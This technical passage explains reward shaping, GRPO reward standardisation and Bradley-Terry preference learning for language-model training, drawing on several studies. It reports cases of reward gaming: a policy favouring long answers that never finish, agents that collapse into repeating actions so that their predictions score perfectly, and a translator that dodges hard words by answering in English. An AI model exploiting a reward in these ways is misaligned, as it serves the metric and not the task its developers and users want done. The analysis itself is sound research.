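A policy that finishes every answer and is right half the time now averages a reward of 0.2, while one that always reaches the length limit before finishing gets 0.6, although its original reward is zero. Finishing gives a higher reward only if the policy is right more than 90% of the time, so on hard problems training would favour long, promising answers that never reach a conclusion.

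The potential of 0.9 could be a good estimate of the answer's chance of success if it were allowed to continue. The error is rewarding the answer for that chance after it has been cut off. Setting the potential of the cut-off answer to zero gives it a total of −0.3, the same as a wrong answer. As Grześ points out, the same text can keep its potential of 0.9 in any response that continues past it.

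### Potentials that change during training

The proof above assumes a fixed potential, but developers often take Φ from a network that is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that a changing potential still leaves the best policy unchanged if the trainer uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the arrival times at s and s′, and the middle terms still cancel when the discounted rewards are added up. Their experiments included random potentials that never converged.

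The shaping terms do not cancel if the code recalculates old potentials. Suppose a program receives 0.6 for reaching a state, and the network then lowers its estimate for that state to 0.4. If the next shaping reward subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.6, the total reward is 0.2 too high. This explains why two 2026 papers can seem to disagree. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites Devlin and Kudenko for the claim that invariance survives a changing potential. *Length Value Model*, which trains a network to predict how much longer a response will run, recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee does not apply directly when the potential and the policy change together. Language model training can easily meet Devlin and Kudenko's condition by scoring a whole batch of finished responses with one frozen copy of the potential, then updating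 it before the next batch.

Mixing old and new batches can also distort comparisons between answers. If a prompt's potential rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a correct answer from the old batch has a stored total of 0.7, while an equally correct new one gets 0.5. Comparing them directly would favour the old answer. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists stored experience, reward normalisation and value estimates built on other estimates among the features of modern training systems that can affect the guarantee.

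A potential can also depend on the policy it helps to evaluate. In the extreme case, Φ(s) is the exact value of the current policy from s onwards. Each policy's shaped return is then its value at the prompt minus that same value, which is zero, so shaped returns no longer distinguish good policies from bad ones. Training can still work because the trainer holds Φ fixed while computing each update, and shaped returns rank policies correctly when Φ is fixed. But a developer cannot monitor progress by plotting the shaped reward.

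The guarantee fails more seriously when the potential depends on actions as well as states. The shaping rewards then sum to an amount that depends on the potential of the first action, which the policy chooses. A learner can correct for this by adding the potential back before it compares actions. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning such a potential from arbitrary advice during training, and claimed that the correction was unnecessary if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this claim was false, and that bad advice could make the learner settle on a suboptimal policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues had missed the flaw because they tested only good advice. The 2020 paper derived the missing correction, but with it good advice no longer sped up learning.

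### Mismatched discounting

Devlin and Kudenko also note that the γ in the shaping formula must be the learner's discount factor. A developer could easily copy a formula with γ = 0.99 into a training program that adds up rewards without discounting. Each potential in the middle of the response is then multiplied by 0.99 when it is added but subtracted in full, so every token after the first subtracts 1% of the potential at that point from the total reward.

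This small error adds up over a response. If Φ stays at 0.5 throughout and is zero at the end, a 1,000-token response loses about 5 points and a 200-token response loses about 1. Ignoring the constant for the prompt, a correct long answer then scores about −4 and a wrong short answer about −1. With negative potentials, the same mistake would raise the scores of longer responses.

### Shaping as a head start

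For tabular Q-learning, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives an exact account of what shaping does. Take two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Q-learning changes an entry in proportion to an error, and the two errors are equal:

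r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The left side is the error of the learner with shaping, and the right side is the error of the learner with the head start. Equal errors produce equal changes, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, including all the common ones, makes the same choices for both learners. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because the initial values are set before those changes are known.

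Seen this way, shaping is only an initial guess about values, and a bad guess can slow learning down. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where a program has to reach a goal, in which finding the goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) likewise cautions that the theorem describes where learning should end up, not how fast, and that a bad potential can delay it arbitrarily. The theorem guarantees no speed-up, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists convergence "5–50× faster" under the theoretical guarantees of shaping. Good potentials may achieve such speeds in some tasks.

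Wiewiora left open what happens when a learner, such as a neural network, cannot represent every state separately. The equivalence still holds if Φ is a fixed term added to the network's output, because the errors and gradients are then the same as with shaping. But developers usually initialise a network by training its weights to predict Φ. It then starts with different weights from a network trained with shaping, so the same error changes it differently. Training on one prefix also changes its estimates for prefixes it has not yet reached, whereas an unvisited table entry keeps its initial value. Methods such as GRPO have no value function to initialise.

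### A thinking reward that changes the objective

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use the shaping theorem to justify a reward for good reasoning. They trained a model to score reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its final answer, using about 103,000 pairs of traces that had all led to correct answers. During GRPO training, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

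1 − α + α × (score between 0 and 1).

The original reward was 1 for every correct answer. The paper sets α = 0.2, so a correct answer instead earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the quality of its reasoning. According to the paper's theorem, this change leaves the set of optimal policies the same.

The proof defines the potential of a prefix as its reasoning score if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. With the prompt's score set to zero, the shaping rewards sum to γᴺ times the score of the finished response. The theorem requires this leftover term to vanish because the potential is zero at every ending, but then the whole thinking reward would be zero. The potential is also not a function of the prefix, because the same prefix can lead to a correct answer in one response and a wrong one in another.

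A small example confirms that the thinking reward changes the set of optimal policies. Suppose two correct responses to a prompt have reasoning scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Under the original reward both earn 1, so an optimal policy may choose either. With the thinking reward they earn 0.9 and 0.98, so only the second is optimal. This change seems intended, since the method's purpose is to favour better reasoning among correct answers.

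A weaker guarantee does hold. Every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, so a policy that could choose freely for each prompt would still answer correctly wherever it could. But a real network may have to compromise between prompts, and then a less accurate policy can earn more. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.1 earns 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74, while one that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.95 earns 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79. The possible loss of accuracy is limited because any policy's reward lies between 0.8 times its accuracy and its accuracy. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the thinking reward must therefore have at least 80% of the best accuracy the network can achieve.

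Zhang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on one group of benchmarks in mathematics and another in science and general reasoning. Average scores were 2.0 to 3.9 points higher than with the correctness reward alone. Invariance cannot explain these gains, because a thinking reward that met the theorem's conditions would have given all correct answers to a prompt the same total reward, and GRPO would have treated them exactly as it did without the thinking reward.

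## Does shaping stay harmless when rewards are normalised within a group?

If a group of responses to the same prompt earns rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, GRPO weights every token in response i by the advantage

**Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the advantages, because the mean shifts by the same amount. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the advantages either, because the numerator and denominator of each advantage scale by the same factor.

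Exact potential-based shaping adds such a constant, so it cancels when each response gets a single total. Shaping rewards that break the theorem's conditions do not cancel, but a developer can normally limit the harm by keeping them small. If a bonus always lies between 0 and b, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus earns at most b less of the original reward than the best policy. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this protection, because the advantages no longer depend on the bonus's size.

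### Four failed answers

Suppose four answers to a prompt all fail and earn only small bonuses for tidy formatting. The mean bonus is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.0224.

| Bonus | Bonus − mean | Advantage | Advantage if all bonuses are 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.03 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

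If the first answer is correct instead and earns 1.02, the advantages become 1.73, −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53, so the bonuses hardly matter. They have a large influence only when all the answers fail or all succeed.

The thinking reward in the previous section gave every correct answer between 0.8 and 1, depending on its reasoning. When all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO rescales these differences into full-sized advantages, and it would do the same if the range were 0.98 to 1. The guarantee of at least 80% of the best accuracy applies to the policy that maximises the thinking reward, and GRPO may not find that policy.

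### A prediction reward that made agents useless

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested this amplification on language model agents. The study lists 74 preregistered training runs, three of them unfinished. The completed runs used ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and HiddenRule-Gym (an artificial world of rooms and devices). Nearly all trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters.

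At each step, the agent predicted simple features of what it would see next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an episode, these rewards add up to between −0.1 and 0.1, while completing an ALFWorld task gives a reward of 10. A policy that maximised the sum of both rewards could therefore fall at most 0.2 short of the best possible original reward, equivalent to two percentage points of success rate.

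The actual losses were far larger. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the trained agents completed.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with prediction reward | The same, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, ALFWorld | 17.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| 4B, ALFWorld | 42.9 | 0.7 | 52.9 |
| 8B, ALFWorld | 45.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| 4B, WebShop with 1,000 products | 60.0 | 0.5 | 57.5 |
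| 4B, WebShop with 1.18 million products | 28.5 | 0.5 | not tested |

Eleven runs in ALFWorld and WebShop kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division throughout training, and all eleven collapsed. In HiddenRule-Gym, the 1.7B model did little better than chance even without the prediction reward, so its success rate had little room to fall.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B agent and compared it with a healthy one. The collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 21% and 4.6 for the healthy agent. The collapsed agent's predictions were perfect because almost nothing around it changed. The paper's title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why an agent that minimises surprise would not stay in a dark room.

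The software normalised every step's prediction reward as a separate sample, rather than first adding up the rewards in each episode. It pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts at a task. If prediction scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, the rewards alternate between 0.05 and −0.05. They add up to about zero over the episode, but dividing them by their standard deviation turns them into advantages of about 1 and −1.

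Weighting each step only by its own reward also prevents the cancellation that makes shaping safe. The previous score is already fixed when the agent acts, so the update favours actions that lead to an accurate prediction. If the trainer also counted later rewards, the next step's reward would subtract the score for that prediction. Pooling also allows larger advantages. By Wang's formula, an advantage cannot exceed 1.5 in a pool of four values but can reach about 14 in a pool of 200. The measured advantages were between 5 and 9.

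These collapses do not contradict the shaping theorem, because the potential here depends on the policy. It scores the policy's own predictions, so the same room can have different potentials for different models. Treating the predictions as part of the state would not restore the guarantee, because the potential would still vary at the end of an episode.

Wang trained the 4B model on ALFWorld with prediction-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Success fell to 1% or less in all three runs, and the largest advantages in failed groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2. The similarity of these values is not enough to show that the prediction reward produced them, because the division also amplifies the 0.1 penalty for invalid actions. At the smallest coefficient, that penalty could account for most of the variation. But the runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and did not collapse.

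Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The prediction reward was then harmless but had no measurable benefit, since the same method without that reward reached 57.9% on ALFWorld. When Wang removed the division only after an agent had collapsed, success stayed at zero for another 50 training steps. Another run kept the division but discarded groups in which every attempt failed, and it reached 40.7%.

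Another test replaced the prediction rewards with random numbers of the same variance. The agent's success rate in the final checks during training was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, but the agent did not collapse completely. Amplified noise was therefore harmful on its own, though less harmful than a reward the agent could control.

Most of these tests used one random seed, and all the models came from one family. The division also does not explain every collapse in the study. When Wang trained the 8B model to predict observations with an ordinary supervised loss, success fell to zero in two of three runs, even though the predictions were not used to compute the advantages.

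### What does standardised GRPO maximise?

Dividing by the standard deviation changes training even without a bonus. If each response's reward depends only on that response, subtracting the mean keeps the expected update pointing along the gradient of expected reward, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The division gives each prompt an additional weight that depends on the current policy and the sampled responses, so standardised GRPO does not in general follow that gradient, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*.

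With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's probability of success on the prompt. This is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1% or 99%, so dividing by it gives prompts at those extremes about five times as much weight as one with 50% success. Training then follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p across prompts instead of the average of p.

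Both of these increase with p, so a tabular policy, which can treat each prompt separately, has the same optimum. A network with shared parameters may have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, and standardising changes these trade-offs. In the first section's example, a policy says "yes" with the same probability p on two prompts. "Yes" is better by 1 on prompt A and worse by 0.6 on prompt B, so following the gradient of average reward raises p. Standardising gives 0.6 the same effect as 1, so the updates from the two prompts cancel on average at every value of p, and training no longer favours the better policy.

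When outcomes are random, the update can favour the worse action even on a single prompt. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a risky one that has a 40% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0.4. The risky action averages 0.64. In a group of two, standardising turns any difference in reward into advantages of 1 and −1. When the two attempts use different actions, the safe one earns more 60% of the time, so training favours it. Subtracting the mean alone would favour the risky action, because it earns 0.5 more when it does better and only 0.1 less when it does worse.

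A developer may also scale rewards deliberately. Matrenok and colleagues wanted a model to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, which makes further improvement on easy problems less valuable. They derive a multiplier for the reward of a correct answer, k(1 − p\*)^(k−1), where p\* is the success probability of the optimal policy for that goal. With k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 when p\* is 0.1 and 0.004 when p\* is 0.9. If the trainer applies the multiplier before standardising, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it completely. They suggest applying it afterwards, dropping the division, or adjusting the strength of the KL penalty for each prompt.

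### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Some developers give a bonus to answers that differ from the rest of their group, to keep a model's output varied. Subtracting the group mean then changes the objective, even without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two equally good answers, and each earns the same bonus for differing from the other. Both rewards equal the mean, so both advantages are zero, as they would be if the answers were identical.

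Gao and colleagues prove that when the bonus depends symmetrically on pairs of answers, GRPO gives it only (K−2)/(2(K−1)) of its proper weight in a group of K. This fraction is zero for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight. The bonus loses weight because an answer that differs from the others also raises their rewards. That increase should count in the answer's favour, but it counts against the answer because it raises the group mean.

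In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. Its squared error was 0.197 before training. After GRPO training with two samples per question, the model mostly gave the majority answer, and its error rose to 0.491 without dividing by the group's standard deviation and 0.508 with it. A corrected method that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.081.

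The effect of the division varied in a simpler test with four possible answers and a bonus for variety. The ideal policy would choose the best answer about 54% of the time. The table gives the percentages Gao and colleagues calculated for GRPO.

| Group size | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 68.6 |
| 6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 79.2 | 71.3 |

The division made almost no difference for groups of three or six, and happened to bring the policy closer to the ideal for groups of four or eight. It did not correct the objective in any of these cases.

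### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards together before computing the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most then dominates the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

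MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately and then adds the results. The table compares it with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. It shows how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
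| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Dr. GRPO beat GRPO in four of the five cases, but it only subtracts the mean, so a reward with high variance can still dominate. MO-GRPO did best in all five.

Equal influence is useful when both rewards matter equally, but not when one is meant to be a small bonus. In the four-answer example, suppose the answer with the bonus of 0.02 is correct and the other three are wrong. Standardising correctness and bonus separately gives the correct answer a combined advantage of 1.73 − 1.34 = 0.39. The wrong answer with the bonus of 0.08 gets −0.58 + 1.34 = 0.76, so training reinforces it more strongly than the correct one.

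Wang tested a safer version that standardised the prediction reward separately and then limited its contribution to 0.1. The agents did not collapse, but in two runs they completed 27.9% and 32.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for ordinary GRPO with the same seeds.

### When the division helps

Standardising has practical advantages. One learning rate can work for rewards on very different scales, and a rare success on a hard problem has a larger effect. Wang reports that Ge and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the size of updates, and prove that it can speed up convergence when differences within a group reflect performance on the task. Wang also cites Bereket and Leskovec (2025), who found that removing the division corrected overconfidence in models trained to predict random outcomes, where much of the variation within a group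 comes from luck.

Removing the division can also help when all the rewards are for the task itself, but the gain may not carry over to new tasks. Without any prediction reward, Wang's 4B agent completed 57.9% of familiar ALFWorld games when trained without the division and 42.9% when trained with it. On unfamiliar games, it completed 44.3% and 42.1% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 140 games.

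A trainer can also normalise rewards using the standard deviation of the whole batch. A small bonus then stays small as long as some attempts elsewhere in the batch succeed. Wang tried this once with the prediction reward, using REINFORCE++. The agent did not collapse, and it completed 48.4% of tasks in the final checks during training, compared with 55.2% without the prediction reward. That difference is within the noise of a single run.

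## What do pairwise preferences reveal about the reward?

The shaping theorem assumes the developer already has a reward. In RLHF, the developer has to infer the reward from people's comparisons, and many rewards fit the same comparisons equally well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can say exactly how much these rewards can differ.

Under that model, people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function and r_A and r_B are the rewards. Since σ is strictly increasing, each win rate p corresponds to exactly one reward difference, ln(p/(1 − p)). If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, the reward differences are 1 and 2. A's reward is then 3 higher than C's, so people should prefer A to C 95% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. But the rewards could be 3, 2 and 0 or 103, 102 and 100, because adding a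 constant to all three leaves every difference unchanged.

Unlimited comparisons therefore determine every reward up to one additive constant, provided that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of responses and that the logistic function correctly links rewards to choices. If the noise in people's judgements followed a normal distribution instead, the same two win rates would imply that A beats C 96% of the time.

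### Ten wins out of ten

With limited data, the best-fitting rewards may not exist. Suppose A beat B in all ten of their comparisons. The likelihood is σ(d)¹⁰, where d is A's lead, meaning A's reward minus B's. It is 0.62 at d = 3, 0.94 at d = 5 and 0.9995 at d = 10. A larger lead always fits better, so no finite lead fits best. If A had won nine of the ten, the best-fitting lead would be ln 9, or about 2.2. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the problem as fitted probabilities that equal 0 or 1.

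Suppose an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A unique finite estimate of the rewards exists if and only if you can get from any response to any other by following the arrows, a property called strong connectivity. Ford found this condition in 1957, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) recount in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. When it fails, some group of responses has never lost to any response outside the group, and raising all the group's rewards by the same amount never makes the fit worse.

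Preference datasets for language models rarely meet this condition. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that most prompts in their training data came with only one pair of responses. If that pair has a single label, the winner has won its only comparison, and a tabular reward model would give it an infinitely higher reward than the loser.

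Shared parameters do not always prevent this. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, a reward model built on LLaMA 7B turns each response into 4,096 features, and it typically scores the response with a weighted sum of them. Some choice of weights will rank any 4,096 comparisons correctly if their feature differences are linearly independent. Scaling up those weights then always improves the fit. Developers keep the scores finite by stopping training early or penalising large rewards.

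### A separate constant for each prompt

Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The comparison graph therefore has a separate component for each prompt, and each component has its own unknown constant.

In the table, the learned reward is 2 too low for every answer to a medical question and 3 too high for every poem. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5.

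| Prompt | Response | True reward | Learned reward | Gibbs probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Accurate | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Medical question | Inaccurate | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Request for a poem | Good | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Request for a poem | Bad | 0 | 3 | 0.12 |

The true and learned rewards give the same Gibbs policy, because each constant cancels in the rescaling, as the shift from shaping did. The constants also don't change the ranking of policies or GRPO's advantages.

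They matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. A rule that accepts any response scoring above 0.5 works with the true reward, but with the learned reward it rejects the accurate medical answer and accepts the bad poem. A developer who keeps the top half of all responses by learned reward for further training would keep both poems and neither medical answer.

Normalising rewards over a whole batch causes a subtler problem. The standard deviation of these four rewards is 0.5 for the true reward and about 2.5 for the learned one. Dividing by it makes the gap between a good and a bad response 2 for the true reward and 0.4 for the learned one. Unless the trainer also rescales the KL penalty, the unknown constants have the same effect as making β five times larger.

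### The unit of reward

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement only because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. Khorasani and colleagues let the noise scale q vary with the prompt, so the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ((r_A − r_B)/q). Comparisons then determine only the ratio of the reward difference to q, so a large difference with a lot of noise can produce the same choice probabilities as a small difference with little noise.

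The Gibbs policy depends on the reward only through the ratio r/β, so doubling the reward's unknown scale has the same effect as halving β. If annotators became twice as noisy, the 73% would fall to 62% and the learned reward differences would halve. Keeping β the same would then constrain the policy to the reference as strongly as doubling β would have before. A developer who chooses β by trial and error will compensate for the unknown scale if it is the same everywhere.

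Noise that varies between prompts is harder to correct, since a single β cannot compensate for it. In the first section's yes-or-no example, "yes" is better by 1 on prompt A and worse by 0.6 on prompt B, and the policy has to treat both prompts alike, so always saying "yes" is best. Suppose annotators are twice as noisy on prompt A. The learned difference there is then only 0.5, less than the 0.6 on prompt B, so training favours always saying "no". The reward model still ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, but the resulting policy earns a true average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

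### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Take all the rewards that would produce the same data, and compute from each whatever the developer wants, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if the result is always the same. Applied to the unknown constants and scales, the test gives these answers:

| Use of the learned reward | Constant for each prompt | One scale for all prompts | Scale for each prompt |
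|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Training a network without a KL penalty | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Training with a KL penalty and a fixed β | Harmless | Changes the strength of the penalty | Changes it differently for each prompt |
| Ranking responses to different prompts | Can reverse the order | Harmless | Can reverse the order |

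Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object. Rescaling a reward model's scores, or training a second model to imitate them, therefore cannot recover the missing constants.

Comparisons of whole responses also do not determine how much of the reward belongs to each token, but this does not affect the ranking of policies, as the section on shaping showed.

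### What a neural network adds and removes

A neural network gives scores that seem comparable across prompts. For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is the number of factual errors, and it learns from comparisons within each prompt that each error lowers the score by 1 point. It then scores a medical answer with no errors 3 points above a history answer with three, although nobody has compared them. It can do this because it assumes that the prompt itself contributes nothing to the reward. If the true reward did include a constant for each prompt, people would still make the same choices, so more data of the same kind could never reveal the mistake.

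Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons identify the reward weights only along directions that affect reward differences. A feature such as prompt length is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference, so the data do not determine its weight. If the other features stay fixed, that weight keeps the value it had before training.

With these links, exact recovery is no longer guaranteed unless the true reward is realisable. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example with three responses whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it cannot produce the other four possible rankings. If the feature is length and people like medium answers best, this reward model cannot match their ranking, however much data it is trained on.

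### When do the data fit the Bradley-Terry model?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do not assume that a true reward exists. They start from the distribution of the data, which consists of prompts with a winning and a losing response. The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when some positive function h satisfies

(frequency of y beating y′) / (frequency of y′ beating y) = h(y)/h(y′)

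for every pair in the data. The reward is then ln h.

Pairwise preferences are guaranteed to fit the Bradley-Terry model if the winner and loser are drawn independently of each other. Suppose response A makes up 60% of winners and 20% of losers, while B makes up 20% of winners and 60% of losers. Then A's reward is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, B's is −ln 3, and A beats B nine times out of ten. The reward depends entirely on how the developer assembled the pairs. If a strong model writes every winner and a weak model writes every loser, the reward model learns the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, even if no one judged the answers. Independence fails when the winner is an edited version of the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations of independence as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong.

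When the model is wrong, training finds the reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. This weighting can change the result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If the dataset has no comparisons of A with C, the best fit puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C by ln 2 each. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

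Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the closest reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training approached that reward in both cases. The average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data cannot eliminate the error for the altered preferences, because no reward fits them exactly.

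### Margin and connectivity on real datasets

For finite samples, Pukdee and colleagues prove an accuracy bound that depends on two quantities. The *margin* is the difference in reward between two responses, and a larger one makes an estimation error less likely to reverse their order. *Connectivity* extends a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, which it reduces to in the tabular case, to any class of reward models. It is the smallest value of a ratio that compares two reward functions from the class. The numerator is the average squared difference between their predicted margins on the training pairs, and the denominator is the variance of their disagreement on test responses to the same prompt. If connectivity is zero, two reward functions can be indistinguishable in training and still disagree about the test responses.

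They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using a linear score on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test set was always UltraFeedback, with new labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
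| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but beat the two safety-oriented datasets, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best with a large margin and fairly high connectivity, but it also matched the test set. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations, and PKU-SafeRLHF did as well as HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins are also hard to interpret. A reward difference of 10 would mean 99.995% agreement, far more than human annotators show, so the learned rewards are probably inflated, as they would be if one response won ten comparisons out of ten.

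### People who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers disagreement caused by information the reward model doesn't have, such as who the annotator is and which instructions they followed. The paper calls this information *hidden context*.

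Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. Grant information is worth 0 to them and 10 to everyone else, while essay tips are worth 1 to all users. Grant information has an average value of 2, twice that of the tips. But a comparison records only which response a person prefers, not how much more they value it, so 80% of comparisons favour the tips and the reward model scores them higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.4.

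Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on uniformly chosen pairs and an unrestricted reward, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response from the set. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted average increases with the reward, so the reward and the Borda count rank the responses in the same order.

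Borda count can overrule a majority. If 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B gets the highest Borda score even though 60% of annotators prefer A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count (excluding itself) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
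| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward although 60% of people think A is the best of the three. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C, A would get the highest reward. Adding several paraphrases of C would increase B's advantage, and Halpern and colleagues warn that generated responses often contain such near-duplicates. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators have an incentive to misreport. Here, A's supporters would put A first by falsely ranking C above B.

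Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. A then wins in the example. But A now beats both B and C in every label, and B always beats C, so the rewards again have no finite best fit.

### Limited reward models and limited agreement

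If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted reward ranks the preferred response higher, because that response also has the higher Borda count. A restricted reward model can rank such a pair wrongly. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues in which the best-fitting linear reward ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The fit minimises the total error over all pairs, and getting a unanimous pair wrong can reduce the errors on other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that polynomial rewards of limited degree have the same problem.

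Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying everyone. They give each response its own correction and find the smallest total correction that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. When majority preferences form cycles, their method drops some of them. They also propose training the linear part to make fewer mistakes without the corrections, which can't be used on new responses. This training produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley-Terry training on a dataset with labels from individual annotators.

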